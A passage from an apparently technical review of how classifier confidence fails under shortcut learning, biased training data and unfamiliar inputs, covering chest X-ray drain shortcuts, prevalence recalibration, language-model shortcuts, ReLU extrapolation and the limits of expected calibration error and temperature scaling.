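Here $Q$ is the average distance between the groups' prevalences and the overall prevalence, and $C$ is the share of the variation in labels that the input and the group leave unexplained. If half of the patients have a drain, and prevalence is 90% among them and 10% among the rest, $Q$ is 0.4. If a quarter of the variation is unexplained, the difference is at least 0.1 for a perfectly trained network. Better training shrinks the subtracted term and so raises the bound. In the experiments, the difference persisted as the training set grew. The bound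 disappears only if $C$ is zero, which means that the input and the group together determine every diagnosis.

### When the group prevalences are accidental

Using the drain as evidence is sound if the disease is as common in each group in use as it was in the training data. If 1% of a hospital's patients without a drain have a collapsed lung, the right confidence in "healthy" is 97% for a patient in that group whose lung appearance is three times as likely with the disease as without it. A doctor who ignored the missing drain would overestimate the risk.

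The harm arises when the prevalences are an artifact of how the data were collected. Suppose the training images come mostly from wards where doctors had already treated nearly every collapsed lung, so only 1% of patients without a drain had a collapsed lung. An emergency department then uses the network on 1,000 patients before any treatment, so none has a drain, and 500 have a collapsed lung. If the appearance in the example occurs in 30% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, 150 sick patients and 50 healthy ones have it. The network predicts "healthy" with 97% confidence for all 200 and is wrong about 150 of them.

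Correcting for the overall prevalence may not help here, because the change is in the prevalence among patients without a drain. If half of the training patients were sick as well, the overall prevalence is the same, and the correction would leave every output unchanged.

### Recalibrating each group to the same prevalence

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, build a repair on this reasoning. Most earlier repairs try to remove the shortcut from the network's internal representation of the image. Kina and Petersen treat shortcut learning as a calibration problem instead: the network has calibrated each group to its own training prevalence, so the repair should calibrate all groups to one common prevalence. Let $r$ be the network's probability of disease for a patient in group $g$, $\pi_g$ that group's training prevalence and $\pi^*$ the common one.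 In odds, the corrected probability $r'$ satisfies

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}.$$

This is the usual prevalence correction, applied to each group separately. For the patient without a drain, with $\pi_g = 0.01$ and $r = 0.029$, setting the common prevalence $\pi^*$ to 0.5 restores the probability of disease to 0.75. The choice of $\pi^*$ does not affect the ranking of patients, but a clinic that wants correct probabilities has to set $\pi^*$ to its own prevalence. Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group on validation images, weighted so that sick and healthy patients count equally.

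The method was tested on two X-ray collections, CheXpert and SIIM-ACR. In the training and validation data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and 75% of patients without a collapsed lung had no drain. The CheXpert experiment used 2,307 images for training, 577 for validation and 100 for testing. The test images were balanced across the four combinations of disease and drain. Cases are aligned when the drain status points to the right label (sick with a drain, healthy without) and misaligned when it points to the wrong one.

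The table gives the CheXpert results for networks trained in the ordinary way. Each value is an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher disease output than a randomly chosen healthy one. Kina and Petersen trained all of DenseNet, an image network. They left MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, which are large pretrained models, frozen and trained only a small classifier on top.

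| Network | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.226 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.757 | 0.568 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.730 | 0.642 | 0.893 |

An AUROC of 0.226 is much worse than chance, and the odds calculation shows how this can happen. In these data, a drain should multiply the odds of disease by 3 and its absence should divide them by 3. If a sick patient has no drain and a healthy patient has one, this raises the healthy patient's odds by a factor of 9 relative to the sick patient's. The network then ranks the two in the wrong order unless the evidence from the lungs favours the sick patient by more than that. The same factor helps the network on aligned cases, so the AUROC there falls from 0.995 to 0.73 when the correction removes it.

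Recalibration uses only the network's final output and the drain status, so it cannot add information about the disease. An AUROC of 0.73 on misaligned cases therefore means that the output still carried information about the lungs. Kina and Petersen conclude that the weakness lies mainly in the final classification step rather than in the features that the network extracts. But an increasing curve for each group preserves the order within that group, so the method doesn't improve the ranking of sick undrained patients against healthy undrained patients. It changes how drained patients rank against undrained patients, and which patients fall on either side of a threshold.

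For the two frozen models, the misaligned score ended up well above the aligned one. If lungs and drains were independent given the disease and the correction were exact, the two scores should be about equal. The gap may arise because drained lungs have partly re-expanded, which makes sick patients with drains harder to recognise once the drain no longer counts. Errors in the drain labels could also contribute.

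CheXpert has no drain labels, so Kina and Petersen trained another DenseNet to detect drains. It had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and they kept only the X-rays with its most extreme outputs. This reduces labelling errors, but it may also select images in which drains are unusually easy for a DenseNet to detect, which would exaggerate the shortcut. The test set has only 25 patients of each kind, so an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. On SIIM-ACR, where people had labelled the drains, the result before correction was less extreme, with an AUROC of 0.991 on aligned cases and 0.496 on misaligned ones. Recalibration was again the best method there. The study measured ranking, so it doesn't show how many errors would pass a given confidence threshold before or after correction.

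The largest practical obstacle to recalibration is that the system must know whether each new patient has a drain. An error here can be worse than no correction. Suppose prevalence was 10% among undrained training patients and 90% among drained ones, and the network gives an undrained patient a 25% probability of disease. The right correction raises this to 75%. If the system wrongly records a drain, the formula lowers the probability to 4%, and the system predicts "healthy" with 96% confidence. Kina and Petersen also tried a training penalty that pulls together the average outputs for drained and undrained patients with the same condition. This method needs drain labels only during training. With MedImageInsight, it gave 0.773 on aligned cases and 0.890 on misaligned ones, slightly better than recalibration.

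Both methods need enough misaligned cases to learn from. About a quarter of the 577 CheXpert validation images were misaligned, a larger share than in many real datasets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several other repairs on datasets where the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of cases. Each misaligned group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. A large network can memorise 8 images without learning what they have in common, and 2 are too few to tune a repair reliably. Delzer and Bender also found that many repairs depend on group labels that are often infeasible to produce by hand.

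### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Kina and Petersen chose their images to create a strong correlation. Studies of X-ray collections that were not selected this way have less clear results. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the frozen image encoder of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. On a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, the final classifier detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. It was poorly calibrated and overconfident in both groups, and slightly worse for patients without drains.

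The gap in ranking is small, but the natural shortcut was also much weaker. In the test images, 14% of patients with drains and 7% of those without had a collapsed lung, so the odds of disease were roughly twice as high with a drain, compared with a ninefold increase in Kina and Petersen's data. Comparing AUROC between groups can also miss the effect, because if drains shifted the log-odds of every patient in a group by the same amount, the ranking within that group would not change. Pedersen and colleagues therefore also attached classifiers to 16 successive blocks of the encoder. Average confidence was similar for all patients through the first 13 blocks. After that, it differed between sick and healthy patients and, among the healthy, between those with and without drains. They read this as a sign of a shortcut in a small part of the image, because earlier work had found that artificial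 marks of this kind affect confidence in the later layers.

The overconfidence may have other causes. The share of patients with a collapsed lung was 3.1% in the training data and 10.4% in the test data, which would disturb calibration even without a shortcut. A network produced the drain labels for healthy patients, and when Pedersen and colleagues examined five images by eye, they found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain".

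Other studies found larger gaps. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a DenseNet had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared several models pretrained on images and text. All but one detected collapsed lungs better when a drain was present, and all seemed overconfident.

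The choice of validation data also affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured confidence in the intermediate layers of networks trained on images with shortcuts. A DenseNet was only mildly overconfident when the shortcut appeared equally often in both classes of the validation images, but much more overconfident when the shortcut was correlated with class as it was in the training images. The paper attributes this to how developers decide when to stop training. They stop when validation results stop improving, and relying on the shortcut does not worsen those results if it also works on the validation images.

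A shortcut need not be a single object that someone could label. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used notes from patients' earlier hospital stays to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray. They then paired patients who had the finding with patients who did not but had nearly the same estimated risk, so that medical history could no longer help tell them apart. The X-ray models did substantially worse on these pairs, as one would expect if they partly inferred a patient's history from the image. But the pairing also removed many easy, low-risk patients without the finding, so Wang and colleagues cannot rule out that high-risk patients are simply harder to diagnose.

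### Language models

The same pattern occurs in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer "yes" when the second sentence reuses words from the first. This works for many sentence pairs but fails for "The judge was thanked by the clerk" and "The judge thanked the clerk". The HANS test set contains pairs for which such shortcuts give the wrong answer.

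Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested language models on HANS and other data with shortcuts. On one type of HANS problem, LLaMA2-Chat-13B was right in 95.9% of the cases where the shortcut worked and 0.8% of those where it failed. GPT-4's scores were 96.7% and 80.0%. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models rarely gave less than 60%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on the data with shortcuts. The models generated these confidence figures as text, so the figures are not softmax confidence.

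*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) has since measured class probabilities on HANS for open models that, like Jev, return probabilities over given options. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 85% on ordinary inference problems. On HANS, its accuracy fell to 66% while its average confidence rose to 88%. Its errors were concentrated in cases where the second sentence repeated part of the first but did not follow from it. Models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did much better, with accuracies of 89% to 94% and calibration errors of 0.03 to 0.09.

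Temperature scaling reduced the smallest model's calibration error on HANS from 0.21 to 0.04, but Delaunay fitted the temperature on labelled HANS examples. A developer who didn't know about the shortcut would have no such examples. The model's confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.68.

Larger models are still vulnerable when their training data contain a strong shortcut. Matton and colleagues trained six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each solution came with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct", which strongly predicted the label in training, but this relationship was reversed in the test. The models' average test AUROC was 0.06 and their calibration error was 0.89, so they assigned near-total confidence to predictions that were almost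 always wrong.

The opinion should multiply or divide the odds by 19 in this experiment, so it should do less damage where the real evidence is stronger. A second task supports this. The same models learned to tell lawyers from paralegals by their biographies, with the person's gender as an equally strong shortcut. After training on balanced data, AUROC was 0.94 for occupations and 0.69 for maths, so job descriptions are better evidence than the models' own checking of the maths. With the shortcut reversed, the occupation models had an AUROC of 0.27 and a calibration error of 0.57, both bad but clearly better than on the maths task.

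Models not trained on the maths task also followed the user's opinion. On the same test, their AUROC was 0.11 and their calibration error was 0.70. The shortcut came from the models' earlier general training, so a developer who used them without further training would not find it in their own datasets.

Matton and colleagues also tried recalibrating the outputs separately for each opinion without using labels. For the models trained on maths grading, one version reduced the calibration error to 0.20 but left the AUROC at 0.44, still below chance. Like AnyJev's correction, this recalibration relies on average outputs, so it cannot separate the model's bias from a real difference in how often the solutions are correct. They got better results by running each solution through the model once with each possible opinion and averaging the outputs. This gave an AUROC of 0.70 and a calibration error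 of 0.15, close to the result of training on balanced data. If the shortcut only adds a constant to the log-odds, this average ranks cases exactly as an ideal predictor without the shortcut would. The method requires knowing what the shortcut is and being able to edit it, which is easy for a sentence of opinion and much harder for a tube in an X-ray.

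## Confidence on kinds of input missing from the training data

Wrong class frequencies, biased labels and shortcuts make training data misleading. If developers never collected some kind of input, the data contains no direct evidence about it, but the network still computes a softmax confidence for such inputs.

ISIC 2019, a public benchmark of skin-lesion photographs, deliberately includes such inputs. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that the benchmark's 25,331 training images fall into eight diagnostic categories, but 2,047 of its 8,238 test images belong to a ninth, "unknown", which has no training images. Softmax divides all the probability among the eight known categories, so its confidence is at least 12.5% for any image, and no combination of the eight probabilities means "none of these". A network that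 assigns every test image to one of these eight categories gets all the unknown lesions wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed about 75%. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* left the unknown images out of its evaluation because its model covered only the eight trained categories. This allows a fair comparison of models on known diagnoses, but it can't show how confident the model would be about any other lesion.

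A classifier is wrong about every member of a class missing from its training data, but it may still be right about inputs from a missing condition or group. A network trained only on X-rays of adults may diagnose children correctly if the disease looks the same in both, but no one can tell from the training data whether it does. Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee of calibration within groups, but it doesn't help with a group that has no training cases.

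### Ambiguity and lack of evidence

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises where classes overlap, so the label would remain uncertain even with unlimited data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for instance when the training data contain nothing like the input. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, illustrate both with a network trained on handwritten digits. Uncertainty is aleatoric for an image halfway between a 1 and a 7 and epistemic for an image of clothing, about which the network has no relevant knowledge.

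Softmax confidence doesn't distinguish between outputs based on many training records and outputs based on few. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training records with one description are coded as strain, as are nine of the ten records with another description. Cross-entropy is lowest at an output of 90% in both cases, although the second estimate is much less certain. If the true share were 60%, ten records would still include nine or more strains about 5% of the time. For a description with no training records, the training loss doesn't favour any output over another.

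Low confidence is a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied pictures that show objects from several classes at once, taken from ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes. Networks trained on ImageNet were unusually uncertain about these pictures, even though the pictures came from the training distribution. Scores based on the logits separated them from pictures of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

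*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured the same confusion in 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, all trained on ImageNet. Softmax confidence ranked familiar images above unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.907 when the familiar images were correctly classified, but only 0.677 when they were misclassified. A selective classifier can tolerate this confusion because it should withhold predictions for both misclassified and unfamiliar images, but unfamiliar inputs that receive high confidence are dangerous.

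### An input of 10

A classifier with a single input shows how such confidence can arise. Let the logit for class A be 0 and the logit for class B be $2x$. Softmax then gives

$$P(B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}},$$

which is logistic regression with a slope of 2. Suppose that all the training inputs lay between −3 and 3.

| Input $x$ | Confidence in B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 99.75% |
| 10 | 99.9999998% |

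The classifier is more confident at 10 than at any input in its training data. The input at 10 might be a typical member of B, belong to a third class, or come from a broken sensor. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the logits by 5 lowers the confidence to 98.2% at 10 and 76.9% at 3, so the input at 10 still ranks above all the training inputs.

The data don't support the figure at 10. A curve that matched this one up to 3 and then fell back to 50% would have the same training loss. Logistic regression can't produce that curve because its logit must be a straight line.

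Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, made the general argument in terms of the decision boundary, the inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. Where training data are plentiful, the boundary lies where the classes overlap, so distance from it is a reasonable guide to confidence. Where data are sparse, the boundary's position may depend entirely on the model's inductive bias, the assumptions built into the model and its training. Distance from the boundary is then "fairly meaningless", and Varshney recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features.

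Suppose the logit for B is $2x + bu$, where $x$ is one feature and $u$ is a second, a sensor reading that was 0 in every training case. For a case with output $p$ and label $y$ (1 for B, 0 for A), the derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ is $(p - y)u$, which is always 0, so training leaves $b$ at its random starting value. If the sensor reads 10 in use and $x$ is 1, the classifier predicts B with 99.9% confidence if $b$ started at 0.5, but A with 95.3% confidence if $b$ started at −0.5. The two versions give identical outputs on all the training data. A penalty on large weights would pull $b$ towards 0, but that replaces a random assumption with the assumption that the sensor doesn't matter.

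More data can shrink the sparse regions, but not always enough. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that systems such as self-driving cars can face so many possible outcomes that training samples can't cover them even thinly.

### Networks far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of deep networks shares this behaviour, even though deep networks can fit curves that logistic regression can't. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A network of ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

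Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. In that region, the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. If $k$ is the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its softmax confidence is

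$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j) \cdot x \,+\, a_j - a_k}}.$$

Every exponent falls towards minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence approaches 100%. Dividing the logits by a temperature only slows this down.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. The result holds for almost all directions, except those where classes tie exactly. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness.

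Hein and colleagues tested the effect on images of random noise. For ordinary networks trained on four image datasets, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 to 28. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the predictions still had more than 95% confidence. So high confidence on meaningless images is possible within the valid range too, although these images were built to produce it.

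In radial basis function networks, by contrast, units respond only to inputs near stored training examples, and Hein and colleagues also proved that the confidence of these networks approaches $1/K$ far from the data.

Laboratory values and sensor readings often have no fixed maximum, and a single one may be extreme. Ulmer and Cinà (2021) studied this case in *Know Your Limits* by scaling only one feature. They proved that a ReLU network's softmax output approaches a fixed value if every logit has a non-zero slope in every feature in the final region. If no two classes also have the same slope in the scaled feature, the confidence approaches 100%. Averaging several networks doesn't remove the problem, because under the first condition the uncertainty of the combined prediction also approaches a fixed value, though not necessarily a low one.

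The first condition can fail when a decision boundary runs parallel to the axis of the scaled feature, because moving along the boundary doesn't change the prediction. In one of their synthetic examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points had at least one zero slope. Their proof doesn't cover categorical features, and they left open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU that is common in language models.

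Many modern networks also use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed spread, so they can't grow without limit. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) concerns the resulting stability. Stable outputs can still be overconfident, because with two classes a logit difference of 4.6 is enough for 99% confidence.

### Why confidence often falls anyway

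Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 across image datasets and networks (chance is 0.5). They attribute this to the last layer and the features that feed into it.

The last layer has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class. Ignoring small constants, the logit for that class is

$$w_k \cdot z = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

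where $z$ is the list of final-layer features for the input and $\theta_k$ is the angle between $z$ and $w_k$. Pearce and colleagues found that training makes the weight vectors about equally long and spreads them out almost evenly. With three classes, they point about 120° apart. If each has a length of 1, the confidence depends on $z$ as follows:

| Final-layer features $z$ | Logits | Softmax confidence |
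|---|---|---|
| Length 6, in the direction of one class | 6, −3, −3 | 99.98% |
| Length 1, in the direction of one class | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 69% |
| Length 6, midway between two classes | 3, 3, −6 | 50% |

High confidence therefore requires strong features in a familiar combination. The later layers of a deep network respond to features that distinguish the training classes, and an unrelated image seldom contains these features at full strength in the usual combination. Its $z$ tends to be shorter or to point between classes, either of which lowers the confidence.

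To test the role of a small network's last layer, Pearce and colleagues fixed that layer's weights in various arrangements and trained the other layers on three classes of handwritten digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC for separating digits from clothing was high only when the fixed weights were evenly spread or when the network was free to learn them. Two networks can thus have the same test accuracy but respond very differently to unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns, and the patterns it classified with the highest confidence had features that resembled digits.

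This filtering can't happen with a single input variable, because there are no features to extract. Pearce and colleagues therefore consider low-dimensional examples a misleading picture of deep image classifiers. Such examples still show what can go wrong when a classifier's input is a short list of measurements.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a related pattern across eight datasets: as inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs often moved towards the constant output with the lowest average training loss. For cross-entropy, this constant is the list of class frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes, confidence would drift towards 10%, which would be a useful warning. But if 95% of the training patients were healthy, it would drift towards 95% confidence in "healthy", and an input unlike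 any in the training data could pass a 90% threshold.

### When an unseen object looks like a known class

Softmax confidence depends on the input only through $z$. If a network maps an unfamiliar input to the same $z$ as a familiar one, both get the same prediction and confidence, and no other score computed from $z$ can distinguish them. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap.

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a score based on distance from the training features separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Fur and ears are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training on these three classes did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. In a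 second example, a network trained on cars and trucks classified clear pictures of dogs as trucks, with about the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much overlap matters compared with extrapolation. They trained a ResNet-18 network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They used entropy as the softmax score because it takes in all the class probabilities and did slightly better than the highest probability alone (an average AUROC of 0.884 against 0.877). They then fitted a statistical model to the final-layer features of the training images. This model can flag an input that lies far from those features even if softmax confidence is high. They attributed the gap between entropy's AUROC and this model's to extrapolation and ambiguity between classes, and the gap between this model's AUROC and a perfect 1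 to overlap.

| Training data | AUROC of softmax entropy | Loss from extrapolation and ambiguity | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.963 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.887 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.909 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
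| Average | 0.884 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

Overlap explains more of the failures on average and for the three colour datasets, but extrapolation and ambiguity matter more for the two simple greyscale ones. The estimate for overlap also includes any errors of the statistical model, since everything the model misses counts as overlap.

### Pre-trained networks

A network pre-trained on a large and varied collection learns features that its final task doesn't require, which should reduce overlap. Pearce and colleagues took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for five tasks, including classifying satellite images, pets and flowers, again using images from the other tasks as unfamiliar inputs. The average AUROC of softmax confidence rose to 0.990, and the loss from overlap was almost zero. But a satellite image is easy to distinguish from a flower, and they caution that softmax confidence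 may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect with softmax confidence when they resemble the known classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The AUROC of softmax confidence was between 0.87 and 0.92 on three collections of images unlike the ImageNet classes, but 0.73 and 0.82 on two collections closer to those classes.

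Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, several of them with large-scale pre-training, on three collections of unfamiliar images. They set each confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and on average 66.5% of the unfamiliar images passed too. If a skin-lesion classifier had the same rates on the ISIC 2019 test set, it would accept about 5,880 images of known lesions and 1,360 of unknown ones. Nearly 19% of the accepted predictions would be wrong because the right answer was not among the classes, before counting any mistakes on known lesions.

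Accepting an unfamiliar input isn't always an error. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted 95.6% of pairs from a dataset based on image captions. Softmax confidence failed completely to detect the new source, but both sources had the same possible labels, so many of the accepted predictions may have been right.

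The features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, and larger models reduce this overlap only slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart by their features, to estimate the best result any score based on those features could achieve. With the largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was still below 0.95 on unfamiliar classes close to those in ImageNet.

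Some of the gains from pre-training also have a simpler explanation, which is that the pre-training data included the test classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and saw a sharp improvement in those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" test images came. Those classes were missing only from the final task, so the improvement can't show how the same models would respond to a class missing from both datasets.

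Higher accuracy does not remove the need for such a test. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 ways of scoring unfamiliarity on their 56 networks. On average, detection improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly at higher accuracies. Some of the training methods that raised accuracy above 76% also made the logits for familiar and unfamiliar images more alike.

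## Why good average calibration can hide wrong confidence

Developers usually check a classifier's confidence on held-out data, which are labelled cases not used in training. They usually summarise the result as the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy. A classifier can have an ECE of zero and still be badly overconfident on some inputs, either because overconfidence in one group cancels out underconfidence in another or because the held-out data have the same bias as the training data.

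### Errors that cancel out

To compute the ECE, a developer sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, for example one bin for everything between 0.9 and 1. With $n$ predictions in total and $n_m$ of them in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n} \,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. The absolute value stops overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another, but within a bin the two can still cancel. Suppose a classifier gives 95% confidence to each of 1,000 predictions, 900 of them for a common group and 100 for a rare one:

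| Group | Cases | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 95% | 882 | 98% | −3 points |
| Rare | 100 | 95% | 68 | 68% | +27 points |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 95% | 0 |

All the predictions fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy agree, so the ECE is zero. Narrower bins wouldn't change that, because every case has the same confidence, and neither would a larger test set with the same mixture. If the two groups became equally common in use, accuracy would fall to 83% while confidence stayed at 95%, and errors per 1,000 predictions would rise from 50 to 170.

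*Just Ask Jev* (2026) used Jev, a commercial decision model, to detect alignment failures, cases in which an AI system does not behave as intended, on a set of benchmarks. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.047 when all the benchmarks were pooled, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. Some of that is chance, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of 0.074 on these test sets. For example, if ten predictions are each 90% likely to be right, exactly nine will be right only 39% of the time. But on 24 of 31 benchmarks, Jev's ECE was above the 95th percentile of what chance alone would produce.

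Jev still ranked cases well within a benchmark, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but its average probability differed from the benchmark's true share of failures by a median of 12.5 percentage points. This error affected decisions made with a cutoff of 0.5, for which the median F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.706. Using ten labelled examples to choose a cutoff for each benchmark raised the score to 0.793, whereas correcting for prevalence with EM, without labels, lowered it to between 0.571 and 0.690.

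### Held-out data with the same bias

Splitting the test results by group would expose the error in the rare group above, but not an error that the test data share with the training data.

In the earlier example, each patient in a group has a 50% chance of a disease, and annotators missed 80% of the group's true cases. A well-trained network predicts "no disease" for all of these patients with 90% confidence. If the same annotators labelled the held-out data, 90% of these patients' test labels would match the prediction, and the ECE would be zero in every group and every bin, although the prediction is correct for only 50% of the patients.

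Biased sampling has the same effect even if every label is correct. In the collapsed-lung example, suppose the held-out set came from wards where doctors had already treated nearly every case. The network's 97% confidence in "healthy" for patients without a drain would then match its accuracy on that set. A perfect result on such data can't show whether the data are biased, because it would be equally perfect either way. Detecting the bias requires cases from the place where the classifier will be used, or labels from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes.

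### Overfitting and temperature scaling

Much of the research on calibration concerns a different problem, which held-out data do reveal. In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this was no longer true of the larger networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, a 5-layer network from the 1990s had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate but far too confident.

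Guo and colleagues attributed poor calibration to a kind of overfitting, though they did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence in them. Late in the training of one ResNet, the loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network classified better but its probabilities got worse. Calibration also got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, or penalized large weights less.

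This overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the training sample and the population it was drawn from, so new cases from that population are enough to measure it and often to correct it. Those cases don't help with training bias, which is a mismatch between that population and the one the classifier is used on.

Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling to correct miscalibration. The developer divides the logits by a temperature $T$, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, raised it to 25.5%, because with 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters to fit and only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on. Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

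In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who used the same single number in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. They also show that the fitted temperature makes the loss the model expects, given its own probabilities, equal to its actual average loss on the calibration data. This single condition applies to the dataset as a whole, so it can correct general overconfidence but doesn't require the probabilities to be right for any particular group.

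If the model makes no mistakes on the calibration data, the best temperature is zero, which means 100% confidence in every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen when the calibration set is too small, and they suggest not allowing temperature scaling to raise confidence. It could also happen if the model relies on a shortcut and the calibration set contains no cases in which the shortcut fails.

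Delaunay reports that a decision model with 27 billion parameters correctly classified all 150 invented descriptions of emergency patients. Its calibration error was 0.091, so its average confidence was about 91%. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.000, so it must have raised confidence to almost 100%. But 150 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, so this confidence could be too high even if real patients resemble the invented ones.

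### Newer networks

Neural classifiers are no longer generally overconfident on ordinary test data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image networks with three newer ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (ECE 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

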